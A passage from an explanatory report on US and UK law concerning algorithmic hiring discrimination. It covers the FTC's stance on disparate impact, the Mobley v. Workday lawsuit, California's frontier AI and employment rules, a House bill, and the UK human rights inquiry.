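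The statement quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's complaint that supporters of disparate impact blame an institution for disparities that exist outside it. Structural critics would agree that many disparities originate elsewhere, but they conclude that an institution which passes the disadvantage on shares responsibility for changing it. Barocas and Selbst expected technical remedies to run into this conflict between anticlassification and antisubordination.

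The FTC also objects to the statistics. Lenders often have no record of a borrower's race, so investigators estimate it from surname and address, and the agency cites high error rates for minorities. Those errors justify caution about any single estimate, but they are a poor reason to stop measuring, because collecting better data would also solve the problem. In the same statement, the FTC calls the four-fifths rule "suspect", although New York City's audits rely on the same ratio.

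Developers can search equally accurate models for a less discriminatory one, which can apply the same rule to everybody. The claim that only racial balancing is safe leaves out this option. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, Free Press also disputes the agency's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and says the law does permit disparate impact claims, a question the courts will have to settle.

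These measures change what federal agencies enforce, but not the statutes themselves. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes that Title VII expressly includes disparate impact, and that neither an agency nor the president can repeal it. Private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to pay for the investigation themselves.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private lawsuit concerns the kind of tool that forwards fewer older applicants. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

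Workday replied that the employers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal district judge in northern California, dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue. She reasoned that employers had delegated part of the traditional hiring task of rejecting candidates to Workday's software, so the company could be liable as their agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections during the period. The company denies that its products discriminate, and neither order decided whether they do.

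The agency theory matters because many employers share the tool and each sees only its own rejections. Workday may be able to compare results across thousands of employers, and can change the product for all of them at once. A lawsuit against Workday can therefore address a shared cause of the rejections that a lawsuit against a single employer would not.

The plaintiffs still have a hard task. They need statistics showing that Workday's software disadvantages older people, even though employers can configure it differently. Under federal age discrimination law, a defendant can then answer that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than the business necessity that Title VII requires. The law doesn't require Workday to use any particular metric or process, but it gives the company a financial reason to find a disparity before a plaintiff does.

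### Separate laws for discrimination and frontier AI

American legislators have mostly dealt with discrimination and advanced AI in separate laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would fall outside that definition, but it would be covered by California employment rules that took effect two days after the governor signed the act. Those rules require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, and they let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias.

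AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes a separate House bill on discrimination, proposed in December 2025. The bill would require evaluations before a company deploys an algorithm and every year afterwards. It would also let individuals sue, which neither of Colorado's laws did. The FTC would have a leading part in enforcement, although under its present leadership it has publicly rejected the theory it would be enforcing.

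### The British committee on human rights

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI regulation in July 2025 and reported in September 2026. Its three announced themes were discrimination, privacy, and remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. The AI Security Institute had dropped discrimination from its work five months before the inquiry began.

The committee was examining the UK, which had no general AI statute. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, and covers age, so an older applicant could challenge the CV screener if she found out about it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on fully automated decisions but kept people's rights to be told about such decisions, contest them and ask for human intervention. These protections are much the same as Colorado's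 and have the same weakness, since each person sees only their own case.

Public bodies in Britain must consider in advance how their policies will affect equality, a duty that private employers still do not have. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to live face recognition in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police. It held that the force had never done enough to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, and it did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. The police lost on this point even though nobody had proved that the software was biased.
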